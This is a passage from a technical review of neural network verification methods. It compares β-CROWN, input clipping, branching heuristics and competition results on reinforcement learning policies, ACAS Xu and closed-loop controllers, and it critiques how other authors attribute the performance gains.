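| Lagrangian decomposition, FSB | 309 s; 38,239; 7% | 166 s; 11,214; 4% | 10.5 s; 368; 0% |
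| Tighter relaxation, BaBSR | 382 s; 12,005; 7% | 166 s; 2,233; 3% | 190 s; 2,492; 2% |
| α-CROWN, BaBSR | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 496 s; 80,520; 9% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6.1 s; 205; 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

Wang and colleagues describe β-CROWN as up to three orders of magnitude faster than search based on linear programming. Measured by average time, β-CROWN with FSB was 20 times as fast on Base, 37 times on Wide and 483 times on Deep, so only Deep comes close to that figure. Part of the gain comes from FSB. When both verifiers use BaBSR, the factors are about 10, 24 and 450. The averages again understate the difference, because the linear programming verifier timed out on at least a third of the properties for every network.

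The difference in hardware has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on an RTX 3090, a much newer card than the one Xu and colleagues had used, and took the times for the other methods from their authors or from a competition report. The number of subproblems is a better guide than time, provided the searches finish. On Deep, where nearly all of them did, moving from α-CROWN to β-CROWN reduced the average number from 2,455 to 205. On Base, the average rose from about 120,000 to 510,000 even though timeouts fell from 17 to 6 per cent, because a faster verifier gets through more of a hard search in an hour.

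The multipliers for splits may not account for the whole reduction on Deep. Xu and colleagues used one set of slopes for the output and all the hidden limits, whereas β-CROWN tunes separate slopes for each layer's limits. That change alone should tighten the bounds.

### Tighter relaxations against more splits

The table also compares tightening each bound with splitting more often. Lagrangian decomposition solves a problem equivalent to the triangle relaxation, one layer at a time, on a GPU. The verifier in the fifth row uses a tighter relaxation, proposed by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, that handles a neuron's inputs separately. Both verifiers use BaBSR to choose splits. The tighter relaxation reduced the number of subproblems on Base from 195,480 to 12,005 and halved the time.

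β-CROWN was faster still, although its bounds in each subproblem are no tighter than the triangle relaxation allows for the same hidden limits. On Base it bounded 42 times as many subproblems as the verifier with the tighter relaxation, but took about 0.4 milliseconds for each instead of 32. On Deep it needed fewer subproblems as well, possibly because it tunes the hidden limits, which the other verifier does not.

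A second experiment compared splitting with methods that tighten the relaxation without splitting. Wang and colleagues stopped β-CROWN early and counted the images it had certified. On one network, a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, CROWN certified 1 per cent of the test images, a semidefinite solver 43.4 per cent and PRIMA, which uses constraints that join several neurons, 44.5 per cent. β-CROWN with FSB certified 70.5 per cent, and an attack showed that no verifier could certify more than 76.5 per cent. The semidefinite solver took more than 20 hours per image, PRIMA 136 seconds and β-CROWN 21 seconds.

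The advantage was smaller on colour photographs. On the largest of the six CIFAR-10 networks in this test trained purely on adversarial examples, PRIMA certified 38 per cent of the images and β-CROWN 46.5 per cent. Attacks succeeded on 35 per cent, so β-CROWN left nearly a fifth undecided. On a residual network from another set, PRIMA and β-CROWN both certified 24.8 per cent, the maximum possible, so splitting could not improve the result.

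### Clipping the input region

*Clip-and-Verify* shrinks the input box during the search to tighten the hidden limits, which β-CROWN otherwise keeps fixed. Besides the inequalities that come from neuron splits, it can use a bound that failed, which makes it useful when the verifier splits inputs. Suppose a·x + d is a linear lower bound on the margin over some box, and its minimum is negative. The property still holds at every input where a·x + d is positive. Only the inputs with

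a·x + d ≤ 0

need more work, so the verifier can shrink the box until it just encloses them.

In the three-neuron network, this is enough to finish the proof without any split. With slopes (1, 1), the bound is −0.25 + 1.5x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ is greater than 1/6. The range of x₁ therefore shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1/6], and the third neuron's upper line drops from (x₁ + 1)/2 to (x₁ + 1)/7. With slopes of 1/14 for the other two neurons,

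m(x) ≥ 0.25 + (x₁ + x₂)/14 + (x₁ − x₂)/14 − (x₁ + 1)/7 ≈ 0.107.

A bound can be good for clipping without having the highest minimum. The slopes (1, 1) gave the lowest minimum of all those tried earlier, −1.75. The slopes with the highest minimum, (1/4, 1/4), give a constant bound of −0.25, which is never positive and so removes nothing from the box.

Zhou and colleagues call shrinking the box relaxed clipping. Their slower variant, complete clipping, works on one neuron at a time and uses the exact region that satisfies the inequality. If the inequality is g·x + h ≤ 0 and the neuron's stored lower bound is a·x + c, the new limit is

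max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in the box of (a·x + c + β(g·x + h)).

The inner minimum is a piecewise linear function of β, with breakpoints only where one of the coefficients aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. The verifier sorts these breakpoints and checks them in order to find the maximum, so it needs no gradient steps. For a neuron with input 2x₁ + x₂ in the example's branch x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, relaxed clipping leaves the lower bound at −3 because the smallest box around the branch is still the full square. Complete clipping raises the bound to −1, the true minimum.

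With several inequalities, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time and may stop before it reaches the tightest bound. For example, if x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both non-negative, then x₁ cannot be negative. But if both multipliers start at zero, the procedure leaves the lower bound on x₁ at −1, which is valid but loose, because the bound improves only when both multipliers increase together.

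An ordinary solver would find the exact limit but take far too long. On one hard ACAS Xu property, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds for a round of complete clipping. Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy when they stopped it after ten iterations. PDLP, a Google solver that suits GPUs, took 4.21 seconds for ten iterations and had no usable bound at that point in 48 per cent of cases. Running a general-purpose solver on a GPU evidently does not make it work as well as a method designed for many small problems.

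### Fewer subproblems, but not always less time

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and changed nothing else. They tested it on two benchmarks that the tool solves by splitting inputs, using an RTX 4090 and 32 virtual CPU cores. The acasxu benchmark uses the ACAS Xu networks and has a limit of 120 seconds per property. The nn4sys benchmark uses networks for tasks inside computer systems. Each cell gives the total time for the properties proved, the number of subproblems and the number of properties proved.

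| Method | acasxu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 281 s; 7,154,387; 138 | 1,581 s; 4,440,252; 194 |
| Relaxed clipping | 151 s; 3,124,100; 139 | 1,194 s; 2,691,750; 194 |
| Relaxed clipping after the split | 150 s; 2,557,715; 139 | 1,166 s; 2,300,894; 194 |
| Complete clipping | 169 s; 1,533,068; 139 | 2,846 s; 2,141,288; 194 |

In the third row, the verifier splits the box and then clips each half. This removes more than clipping the whole box would, with almost no extra computation.

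Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems on acasxu by 79 per cent, mostly because of property 73. That property took about 5.5 million subproblems without clipping, roughly three quarters of the total, and 112,431 with complete clipping, and its time fell from 19 to 3.6 seconds. The one extra proof was of property 65, which timed out without clipping and took 7 seconds with complete clipping. On the simpler properties, complete clipping halved the average number of subproblems, from 12,615 to 6,350, but the average time rose slightly, from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds.

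On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but made the verifier 80 per cent slower, because each subproblem took almost four times as long. The verifier could already solve all 194 properties without it. Relaxed clipping avoided nearly as many subproblems and reduced the running time by a quarter. On lsnc, a benchmark of Lyapunov conditions for controllers, complete clipping removed 96 per cent of the subproblems and was the fastest variant.

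### Clipping and cutting planes on image networks

For image classifiers, α,β-CROWN splits hidden neurons. Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN and BICCOS, each with and without complete clipping, all on the same machine with an RTX 5090. BICCOS derives cutting planes from solved subproblems. The table gives the number of instances proved and the average number of subproblems for those instances. The number in brackets is an upper limit on how many instances any verifier could prove.

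| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (29) | 20; 30,950 | 25; 12,730 | 22; 20,191 | 27; 14,033 |
| cifar100 (168) | 119; 1,536 | 121; 770 | 126; 153 | 131; 122 |
| tinyimagenet (157) | 135; 831 | 138; 498 | 140; 188 | 144; 118 |

Cutting planes helped more than clipping on oval22 and on all seven smaller classifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested. Clipping helped more on cifar100 and tinyimagenet, whose networks are substantially larger. The gains are roughly additive. On oval22, for example, cuts added five proofs, clipping added two, and the combination added seven. This is consistent with cuts tightening the final relaxation and clipping tightening the bounds on hidden neurons.

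Each method's average covers only the instances it proved, so comparing the averages requires some care. On oval22, the combination has a higher average than BICCOS alone, but it also proved two more instances, which were presumably hard.

GCP-CROWN, which gets its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, proved as many oval22 instances as BICCOS but took an average of 64 seconds, compared with 32 for BICCOS. On cifar10-resnet, each proved 63 of the 72 instances, with GCP-CROWN averaging about 18 seconds and BICCOS about 17. β-CROWN proved 60, averaging 9 seconds. Zhou and colleagues give no GCP-CROWN results for cifar100 or tinyimagenet.

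None of these methods decides every instance on the harder networks. The best combination left 37 cifar100 instances undecided. On a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, clipping halved the average time to 11 seconds but raised the share of instances proved only from 59 to 61 per cent, against an upper limit of 100 per cent.

Refining every hidden neuron during clipping takes too long on an image network, so Zhou and colleagues rank the neurons by the intercept term of BaBSR and refine only the highest in each layer. On tinyimagenet, refining the top 20 per layer led to 342 subproblems and 15.1 seconds on average. Refining all of them reduced the subproblems to 278 but increased the time to 22.7 seconds. Refining 20 neurons picked at random led to 381 subproblems and 18.1 seconds.

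The method of choosing neurons also affected how many were worth refining. Refining 20 neurons per layer instead of 10 reduced the time by about a second when BaBSR ranked them, but increased it by almost two seconds when they were chosen at random. On a smaller image network, refining 20 neurons per layer produced two more proofs than no clipping in the same average time. Refining all of them produced only one more and nearly doubled the time.

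### Changing only the branching rule

The last two rows of the large table are the cleanest test of a branching heuristic, because Wang and colleagues ran both versions of β-CROWN themselves, with the same bounding method on the same machine, and changed only the rule for choosing which neurons to split. Replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the average time by 48 per cent on Base and 34 per cent on Wide, and solved three more properties per hundred on Base and one more on Wide. On Deep, it reduced the number of subproblems from 205 to 41 but the time only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds.

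The size of the search tree can be a misleading guide to running time, as it is on Deep. The verifier could bound up to 1,024 subproblems per batch on Deep, so in a search with 205 subproblems, all the open ones usually fit into a single batch. Removing most of them leaves GPU capacity idle and saves little time. Much of the 6 seconds probably goes into computing the first bound, a step that no branching rule can speed up.

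FSB appears to help far more with Lagrangian decomposition. The average time on Deep fell from 266 to 10.5 seconds, and the share of timeouts on Base fell from 20 to 7 per cent. FSB may not account for all of this improvement. Wang and colleagues describe the branching rule as the only difference, but De Palma and colleagues' verifier also adjusts the number of gradient steps per subproblem as the search goes on.

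Another alternative to BaBSR is a learned rule, which uses a graph neural network to predict good splits from the structure of the verification problem. With linear programming bounds, this rule roughly halved the number of subproblems on Base and cut timeouts on Deep from 39 to 4 per cent. Davis and colleagues object that such a rule must be trained in advance and is usually tied to the kind of problem it was trained on. FSB needs no training. With Lagrangian decomposition, it averaged 38,239 subproblems on Base, compared with 67,938 for the learned rule.

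Evidence about very simple branching rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues list results for MIPplanet, a mixed-integer solver that splits unstable neurons at random. It timed out on 68 per cent of the Base properties, compared with 36 per cent for linear programming with BaBSR. On Wide it timed out slightly less often, on 46 per cent against 49. Because MIPplanet also uses a different solver, neither result is strong evidence about the effect of random splitting alone.

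### Looking two splits ahead

Lookahead branching takes more work per decision than FSB. For each candidate, the verifier bounds two subproblems after the first split and four after the second. Davis and colleagues used ten candidates in the verifier Marabou, so one decision takes 60 rounds of bound propagation, compared with 20 for a search one split deep. They therefore use lookahead branching only near the top of the tree.

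Davis and colleagues compared lookahead in Marabou with BaBSR and with pseudo-impact, previously Marabou's best heuristic. The benchmarks included nn4sys, properties based on neuron activation patterns, and four digit classifiers, one with 20 layers of 20 neurons and the others with two, four and six layers of 256. They also added lookahead to α,β-CROWN, using BaBSR scores to choose the candidates. They report consistent speed-ups in both tools and, in the best case, 57 per cent more instances solved.

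Marabou also uses lookahead to fix the states of neurons without splitting them. If a trial split on one neuron leaves another active in both branches, that other neuron must be active in the whole subproblem. Part of Marabou's gain may therefore come from fixing neurons rather than from choosing better splits. Davis and colleagues left this step out of α,β-CROWN because tighter bounds on hidden neurons can make CROWN's rule select different slopes and so loosen its bounds. Without this step, the α,β-CROWN results better isolate the effect of the branching rule.

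### The order of the search

The order in which a verifier takes subproblems off its list matters less on a GPU than on a CPU. Both α-CROWN and β-CROWN remove a full batch at a time, or the whole list if it is shorter than a batch. On Deep, the list usually fits in one batch, so the order makes no difference. On Base, β-CROWN with FSB bounded about 208,000 subproblems on average, which is at least 200 full batches, so some subproblems have to wait.

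Waiting can delay the discovery of a counterexample. If the property is true, the order of subproblems has only indirect effects. A search that always continues with the newest subproblems keeps its list short, while one that explores all branches evenly may fill the GPU's memory. Xu and colleagues set their limit of 12,000 open subproblems for this reason. The order also affects BICCOS, which can use a cut only after proving the subproblem it comes from. Settling a few branches early gives it more cuts for the others.

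Clipping processes the inequalities one after another, so the verifier must also choose their order. Zhou and colleagues tried starting with the ones whose boundaries are closest to the centre of the box. On one acasxu property, this improved about 4 per cent of 470 million hidden-layer bounds. The median improvement among those was 0.03 per cent, though a few improved enormously.

### When a better choice repays its cost

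Each of these changes reduces the number of subproblems but increases the time spent on each. Dividing the averages or totals above gives both factors. The time per subproblem includes choosing splits and computing the first bound.

| Change | Factor by which subproblems fall | Factor by which time per subproblem rises | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule instead of BaBSR, linear programming, Base (easy) | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
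| FSB instead of BaBSR, β-CROWN, Base | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| FSB instead of BaBSR, β-CROWN, Deep | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Tighter relaxation instead of Lagrangian decomposition, Base | 16.3 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| Complete clipping, acasxu | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Complete clipping, nn4sys | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |

A better branching rule is worthwhile when each bound takes a long time to compute. The learned rule added only about 0.15 seconds per subproblem to a linear program that already took 0.9 seconds. The same overhead would drastically slow β-CROWN, which handles a subproblem on Base in less than a millisecond. Faster bounding therefore makes complex branching rules harder to justify, unless the verifier can evaluate many candidates together on the GPU or apply the rule only near the root, where one decision affects the whole tree.

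The difficulty of the instance matters at least as much. Most acasxu properties take about a second with or without clipping, so a tighter bound can save almost no time on them. On property 65, the verifier timed out without clipping and found a proof in 7 seconds with it. It is hard to predict reliably which properties will be difficult, but a verifier can start with the faster method and use the more compute-intensive one only on properties that are still open after a few seconds. The only added time is those few seconds on the hard properties.

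## Evidence from reinforcement learning policies

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, rewarding better outcomes. Many of the resulting networks are tiny compared with image classifiers, and they take a handful of state variables as input instead of thousands of pixels. But a policy acts repeatedly, and its earlier actions affect which states it reaches, so a verifier may have to check it around thousands of states. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on such policies and credited the good results of α,β-CROWN to tight relaxations and efficient branching. Results from the annual verification competition are much stronger evidence for the good results than for that explanation.

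### Early bounds on action values

Linear bounds were used in reinforcement learning before α-CROWN existed. Many agents use a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each action, and take the action with the highest estimate. In 2019, Lütjens, Everett and How used CROWN-style bounds to make agents choose more cautiously under sensor noise. For each action, their method computes a lower bound on the estimate over all states the noise allows, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

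Suppose going forward has a value of 10 at the measured state but a lower bound of 2 over the box, while turning left has a value of 8 and a lower bound of 6. An ordinary agent goes forward and the cautious one turns left. The method needs only one bound per action and no branching, so it can run while the agent is operating. Its guarantee covers only the network's output, so if the network overestimates the value of turning left, the bound includes that error. A loose bound can also make the agent reject an action whose true worst case is better than that of the action it chooses.

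### Three policies under sensor noise

Later benchmarks check a finished policy instead of correcting it as it runs. Most comparisons use a benchmark set with policies for three tasks, from *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022).

- In CartPole, a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright by pushing left or right. The state has four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole.
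- In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land gently. It has eight state variables, including its tilt and whether each leg touches the ground, and four commands: fire the main engine, fire either side engine, or do nothing.
- In Dubins Rejoin, an uncrewed aircraft has to join a lead aircraft in formation. The name refers to a simple model of a vehicle that steers in a plane.

All three policies are fully connected ReLU networks with 4 to 8 inputs and 128 to 512 neurons. Some have fewer neurons than an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs.

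Each property fixes a state and a noise level and requires that no noise within that level changes the command. For example, if the lander fires its main engine at the nominal state, the verifier has to prove that three margins are positive, one for each of the other commands.

Unlike the earlier rule that a robot must not drive into an obstacle, this requirement forbids every change of command, including harmless ones. Any policy that uses more than one command and whose scores vary continuously with the state has states where the top two scores are equal. Near such a state, even tiny noise can change the command, so a refuted property may show only that the state lies near a decision boundary. The share of false properties depends largely on which states and noise levels the benchmark's author picked.

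Across the 2022 competition and a rerun in 2023, tools proved up to 194 properties and refuted 103, so the benchmark has at least 297 instances. The rules capped a benchmark's combined time limits at six hours, so the average limit was at most 73 seconds per instance. Most tools needed a tiny fraction of that. The table gives the 2022 results, with typical times from the first 84 instances.

| Tool | Main technique | Proved | Refuted | Typical time |
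|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and branching | 193 | 103 | 0.3 s |
| VeriNet | Linear bounds and branching | 193 | 103 | 0.1 s |
| MN-BaB | Linear bounds, multi-neuron constraints and branching | 193 | 103 | 0.2 s |
| PeregriNN | Interval bounds and linear programming | 193 | 103 | 0.1–0.2 s |
| nnenum | Reachable sets and neuron splits | 191 | 103 | under 0.05 s |
| Marabou | Constraint solving, descended from Reluplex | 191 | 103 | 0.05 s |
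| Debona | Linear bounds, based on an older VeriNet | 153 | 99 | 0.05 s |
| AveriNN | Merging similar neurons | 92 | 8 | a few seconds |
| CGDTest | Gradient search for counterexamples | 10 | 24 | under 0.3 s |
| VERAPAK | Sampling and partitioning | 0 | 4 | 3–9 s |

The first six tools are almost impossible to tell apart. α,β-CROWN had the fastest time, or tied for it, on all 296 instances it solved, while VeriNet did so on 292 and nnenum on 283. The scoring counted any time below one second as one second and treated differences of up to 0.2 seconds as ties. These networks are too small to benefit much from a GPU, and in raw times α,β-CROWN was usually slower than nnenum and Marabou, which ran without one.

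### Checking many states

The benchmark's networks come from research on closed-loop robustness, where a verifier has to solve the single-step problem repeatedly. For that use, start-up time matters more than anything in the table. In 2022, α,β-CROWN took 6.7 seconds to start, about twenty times as long as it spent on a typical instance. Restarting it for each of 296 instances would take 33 minutes, while the verification itself would take roughly a minute and a half. Marabou started in 0.2 seconds. The competition subtracted start-up times because a real user would load the tool once and keep it running, and Müller and colleagues suggest a batch-processing mode for future contests.

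Even with no start-up time, the number of states can become the main obstacle. Suppose a user divides each input's range into ten parts and checks a property on every box, at 0.3 seconds per box. CartPole's four inputs give 10,000 boxes, which take 50 minutes to check, while eight inputs give 100 million, which take almost a year. Running many boxes together on a GPU would shorten both times, but eight inputs would still need 10,000 times as many boxes as four.

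### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the oldest of the common policy benchmarks, although its networks did not learn by trial and error. Engineers first computed a large table of advisories by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the outcomes of encounters to the best action in each state. They then trained networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Katz and colleagues describe how the designers fixed two of the seven state variables, using 5 values for the previous advisory and 9 for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each combination has its own network, which gives 45 networks with the other five variables as inputs. Each network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

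The benchmark has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for 186 instances in total. The first property, φ₁, covers encounters in which the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold. The intruder may be in any direction and on any heading, so the input region is far larger than a box that covers only sensor noise. The networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can still split the region into small boxes.

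*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports results with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The last column of the table gives the average time for φ₁, excluding start-up.

| Tool | Proved, of 139 | Refuted, of 47 | Average time on φ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 2.2 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 46 | about 2.7 s |
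| NeuralSAT | 138 | 46 | 3.3 s |
| PyRAT | 137 | 45 | 3.5 s |
| Marabou | 135 | 46 | 12.5 s |
| NNV | 68 | 27 | none solved |

Verification originally took from seconds to days, but by 2023 only a few instances in the benchmark still separated the leading tools. On one of these, an instance of the second property, nnenum took 4 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 59, and the other four tools timed out. Clipping has since cut α,β-CROWN's total time on this benchmark by almost half.

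The instance that α,β-CROWN missed tests the rule against strong turns at large vertical separation, which Reluplex had also failed to settle. NeuralSAT refuted the rule in 5 seconds, nnenum in 31 and Marabou in 63. α,β-CROWN received a penalty, which the competition imposed for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample.

Averages can hide how uneven these times are. nnenum took less than 2.5 seconds on 44 of the 45 φ₁ instances and 61 seconds on the remaining one, three fifths of its total time. A single hard instance can therefore reverse the order of two tools in a plot of cumulative time.

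### The 2026 comparison

Marzari and colleagues plot cumulative time against the number of properties verified, with φ₁ in one panel and the policy tasks in the other. They conclude that many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ on the policies, where methods based on bound propagation consistently outperform exact solvers as the number of instances grows. They find "promising scaling" for α,β-CROWN and for ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox written in Julia.

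The policy benchmark dates from 2022, but the cited 2023 competition report includes an unscored rerun of the older instances by five tools. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each solved 296 instances, nnenum 294, PyRAT 290 and NNV 267. Marabou, VeriNet, MN-BaB and PeregriNN have policy results only from 2022, so a plot that included them would mix results from two years. ModelVerification.jl did not enter in either year, so its times must come from separate runs.

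The finding that tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu depends on the choice of property φ₁, which five of the six tools in the 2023 table proved on all 45 networks. The 2022 results for the full benchmark show the opposite of the pattern Marzari and colleagues describe. MN-BaB matched α,β-CROWN exactly on the reinforcement learning policies but solved 156 ACAS Xu instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 185.

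The contrast with exact solvers is also weak. Marzari and colleagues classify Marabou and NeuralSAT as exact solvers, but NeuralSAT tied with α,β-CROWN on the policies in 2023, and Marabou solved only two fewer instances in 2022. Both tools compute bounds by abstraction as well as searching over neuron states, so the categories overlap. The differences in cumulative time may well be real, but on most instances the tools each take only a fraction of a second.

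### What ModelVerification.jl adds

ModelVerification.jl would be useful evidence if it were an independent method that scaled for the same reason as α,β-CROWN. It is instead a collection of methods. Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024), in *ModelVerification.jl*, present a common branch-and-bound program with three replaceable parts:

1. a search method, which decides the order of the subproblems;
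2. a split method, which decides how to cut a subproblem;
3. a propagation method, which computes bounds or reachable sets for each piece.

For the third part, the user can choose interval arithmetic, CROWN, the methods of α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, or one of several geometric representations. One of these, the zonotope, describes a set by a centre and a weighted sum of shared error terms, so it keeps some of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose. The toolbox also handles neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network gives the rate of change of a state. Wei and colleagues list these among the models that α,β-CROWN does not support.

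A result for "ModelVerification.jl" is therefore hard to interpret without the settings. If the run used the toolbox's version of α,β-CROWN, the comparison includes two implementations of the same method. If it used zonotopes, good scaling would count against the idea that tuned linear relaxations are essential. Marzari co-wrote both the toolbox and the 2026 survey, which is another reason to report the settings with the curve.

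The ranking in Wei and colleagues' own test on φ₁ depends on how time is measured. They report an average of 3.34 seconds for their toolbox, 8.37 for α,β-CROWN, 9.12 for PyRAT and 13.60 for Marabou. They ran the toolbox on a machine of the type the competition offered for CPU-based tools, and took the other times from the competition. The figures for α,β-CROWN and Marabou match the 2023 times with start-up added back, which are 2.7 plus 5.7 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 12.5 plus 1.1 for Marabou. Without start-up, α,β-CROWN's average is below the toolbox's, so which of the two is faster depends on how much start-up time the 3.34 seconds include. The comparison covers only the three top-ranked tools overall, so it omits nnenum, which averages about 3.1 seconds even with start-up.

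A second experiment by Wei and colleagues is more informative about size. They used a zonotope method to check two residual networks, each on 100 colour photographs with a small black square added at random. The 100 checks took 94 seconds on a network with 112,000 parameters and 1,086 seconds on one with 123,000. The second network has only 10 per cent more parameters, so the parameter count alone would have been a very poor guide to the running time. It also has nine convolutional layers instead of five, and more of its properties were true.

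### Do relaxation and branching explain the results?

Marzari and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because the controlled experiments on image classifiers showed large gains from tuned slopes, split constraints and better branching rules. The policy results cannot confirm it, because they come from comparing whole programs that differ in many ways.

In more than a third of the solved instances, the property was false. A verifier settles these instances by finding a counterexample, which may not require a tight bound or a good split. The six leading tools of 2022 all found counterexamples to the same 103 properties. Marzari and colleagues recommend solvers based on satisfiability for finding counterexamples, but on these policies the tools based on linear bounds did just as well.

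The true properties were solved in a few tenths of a second, so branching could make little difference to solving time. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes before any split may have been enough for many instances, and the rest could still have needed only a very small search. Halving every input once gives 16 boxes for CartPole and 256 for LunarLander, few enough for a GPU to bound in one batch, so a poor branching rule might take hardly longer than a good one.

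Debona and VeriNet show that the type of method is not a reliable guide to why one verifier solves more instances than another. Debona grew out of the 2020 version of VeriNet, and both use linear bounds, though Debona also has a slower mode with separate upper and lower bounds for each neuron, as in CROWN. In 2022, Debona solved 252 instances and VeriNet solved 296. That gap is much larger than the one between VeriNet and Marabou, even though Marabou works quite differently from VeriNet.

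Tuning and hardware add further differences. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that teams could tune their tools for each benchmark and, in practice, for each network. Many of the most successful tools choose among several strategies, and the choice can change their performance significantly. In the 2023 rerun, the two tools that solved the most instances were the only two run on GPU machines. PeregriNN had solved just as many on a CPU the year before, so a GPU was not necessary to reach that total, but it may have affected the times.

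The benchmark's policies have at most 512 neurons and eight inputs. The results show that current tools can check a small network around many states, but they provide almost no evidence about large policies or policies that read camera images. Each property also covers only a single step, so a policy can pass every check and still crash, because the checks ignore what the command does to the system.

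### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would change one part of one program at a time, which the design of ModelVerification.jl makes fairly easy. An experimenter could fix the search and split methods and bound the same subproblems with interval arithmetic, CROWN's fixed slopes and tuned slopes. They could then fix the bounding method and compare halving the longest side, halving the most sensitive input and splitting neurons. Testing every combination would also show whether the choices interact, since a good branching rule may matter less when the first bound is already tight.

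Such a test should count the true properties separately and record how many the first bound proves. It should report both the number of subproblems and the time, and keep the machine, batch size and counterexample search the same throughout.

It would also need harder instances, because six tools each solve at least 294 of the benchmark's roughly 297 instances, which leaves little room to measure the effect of any component. One way to get them is to increase the noise around each state until some versions of the program time out, which would test the method on larger regions. Another is to train wider and deeper policies for the same task, which would test it on more neurons. The existing results combine the three tasks into one total, so they don't separate either effect from differences between the tasks.

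### Finding all the unsafe states

Verifying the policies becomes much harder when the goal is to find all the unsafe states instead of checking whether one exists. The full set of inputs that lead to a given kind of output is called a preimage. An engineer could use it to collect training data where the policy fails, or to build a fallback controller that takes over in those states. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem such as 3-SAT, not just finding one.

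Linear bounds also help here because, as in clipping, a bound that fails to prove the property over the whole box can still prove it in part of the box. In the three-neuron network, slopes (1, 1) prove the property on about 42 per cent of the square, and slopes (0, 0) prove it on another 25 per cent. To locate unsafe inputs, a verifier computes an upper bound on the margin and keeps the part of the box where this bound is zero or less.

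PREMAP, a method based on linear relaxation, combines such inner approximations with outer ones, which contain the whole target set and possibly other inputs. Marzari and colleagues compare it with two sampling-based methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe. Coverage is the share of the target set that a method finds.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
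| LunarLander | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP took about 100 times as long on CartPole as α,β-CROWN typically takes to check one state, and about 2,000 times as long on Dubins Rejoin. These ratios are rough because the regions differ. PREMAP also took nearly eight times as long on Dubins Rejoin as on LunarLander, even though LunarLander has the most inputs in the benchmark. Extra inputs therefore cannot explain the difference, which is probably due to the size of the network or the shape of the unsafe set.

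PREMAP's results have an approximation error of zero but leave more than a fifth of each set unlocated, so an engineer cannot treat the remaining states as safe. Doing so would require an outer approximation tight enough to be useful, and Marzari and colleagues judge that methods of this type still scale poorly to large policies.

An exact method took 6,352 seconds to compute the set for VCAS, a network for vertical collision avoidance, while PREMAP covered 91 per cent of the set in 13 seconds. The exact method also tends to run out of memory on larger networks because it breaks the set into too many pieces.

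The sampling methods were faster than PREMAP on every task, and on Dubins Rejoin RF-ProVe covered more of the set in a tenth of the time. But they allow errors of up to 0.5 per cent, and their guarantee is probabilistic. The figures come from Marzari's own group, which developed both sampling methods. A small error matters little when choosing where to collect more training data, but a region that may contain exceptions is not enough for a safety certificate.

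## Evidence from controllers in closed loop

A closed-loop proof has to include what the policy benchmarks leave out, the effect of each decision on the system. It combines the policy π with the dynamics f, a model of how the system responds, into one function

xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ) = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)),

and covers every trajectory that starts in a given set of states. The state is usually short, often between two and twelve numbers, yet some of these proofs keep a GPU busy for a day.

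### Why safe decisions are not enough

A car is heading for a wall, and its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. A step-wise rule might require the car to brake whenever the wall is within 10 metres. A policy can obey this rule in every state and still crash. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall if it starts braking only at 10 metres.

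Robustness checks have the same limitation. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still become unsafe, because errors compound over a long run. The policy may also reach states that nobody thought to check.

### Reachable sets, one step at a time

The most direct remedy is to track the whole set of possible states. The verifier starts with a box of initial states, bounds each component of g over it, and takes the resulting box as the set of possible next states. Li and colleagues describe how to do this with auto_LiRPA, which treats policy and dynamics as one computation graph. Repeating the step gives a sequence of boxes that together contain every trajectory. If no box contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step.

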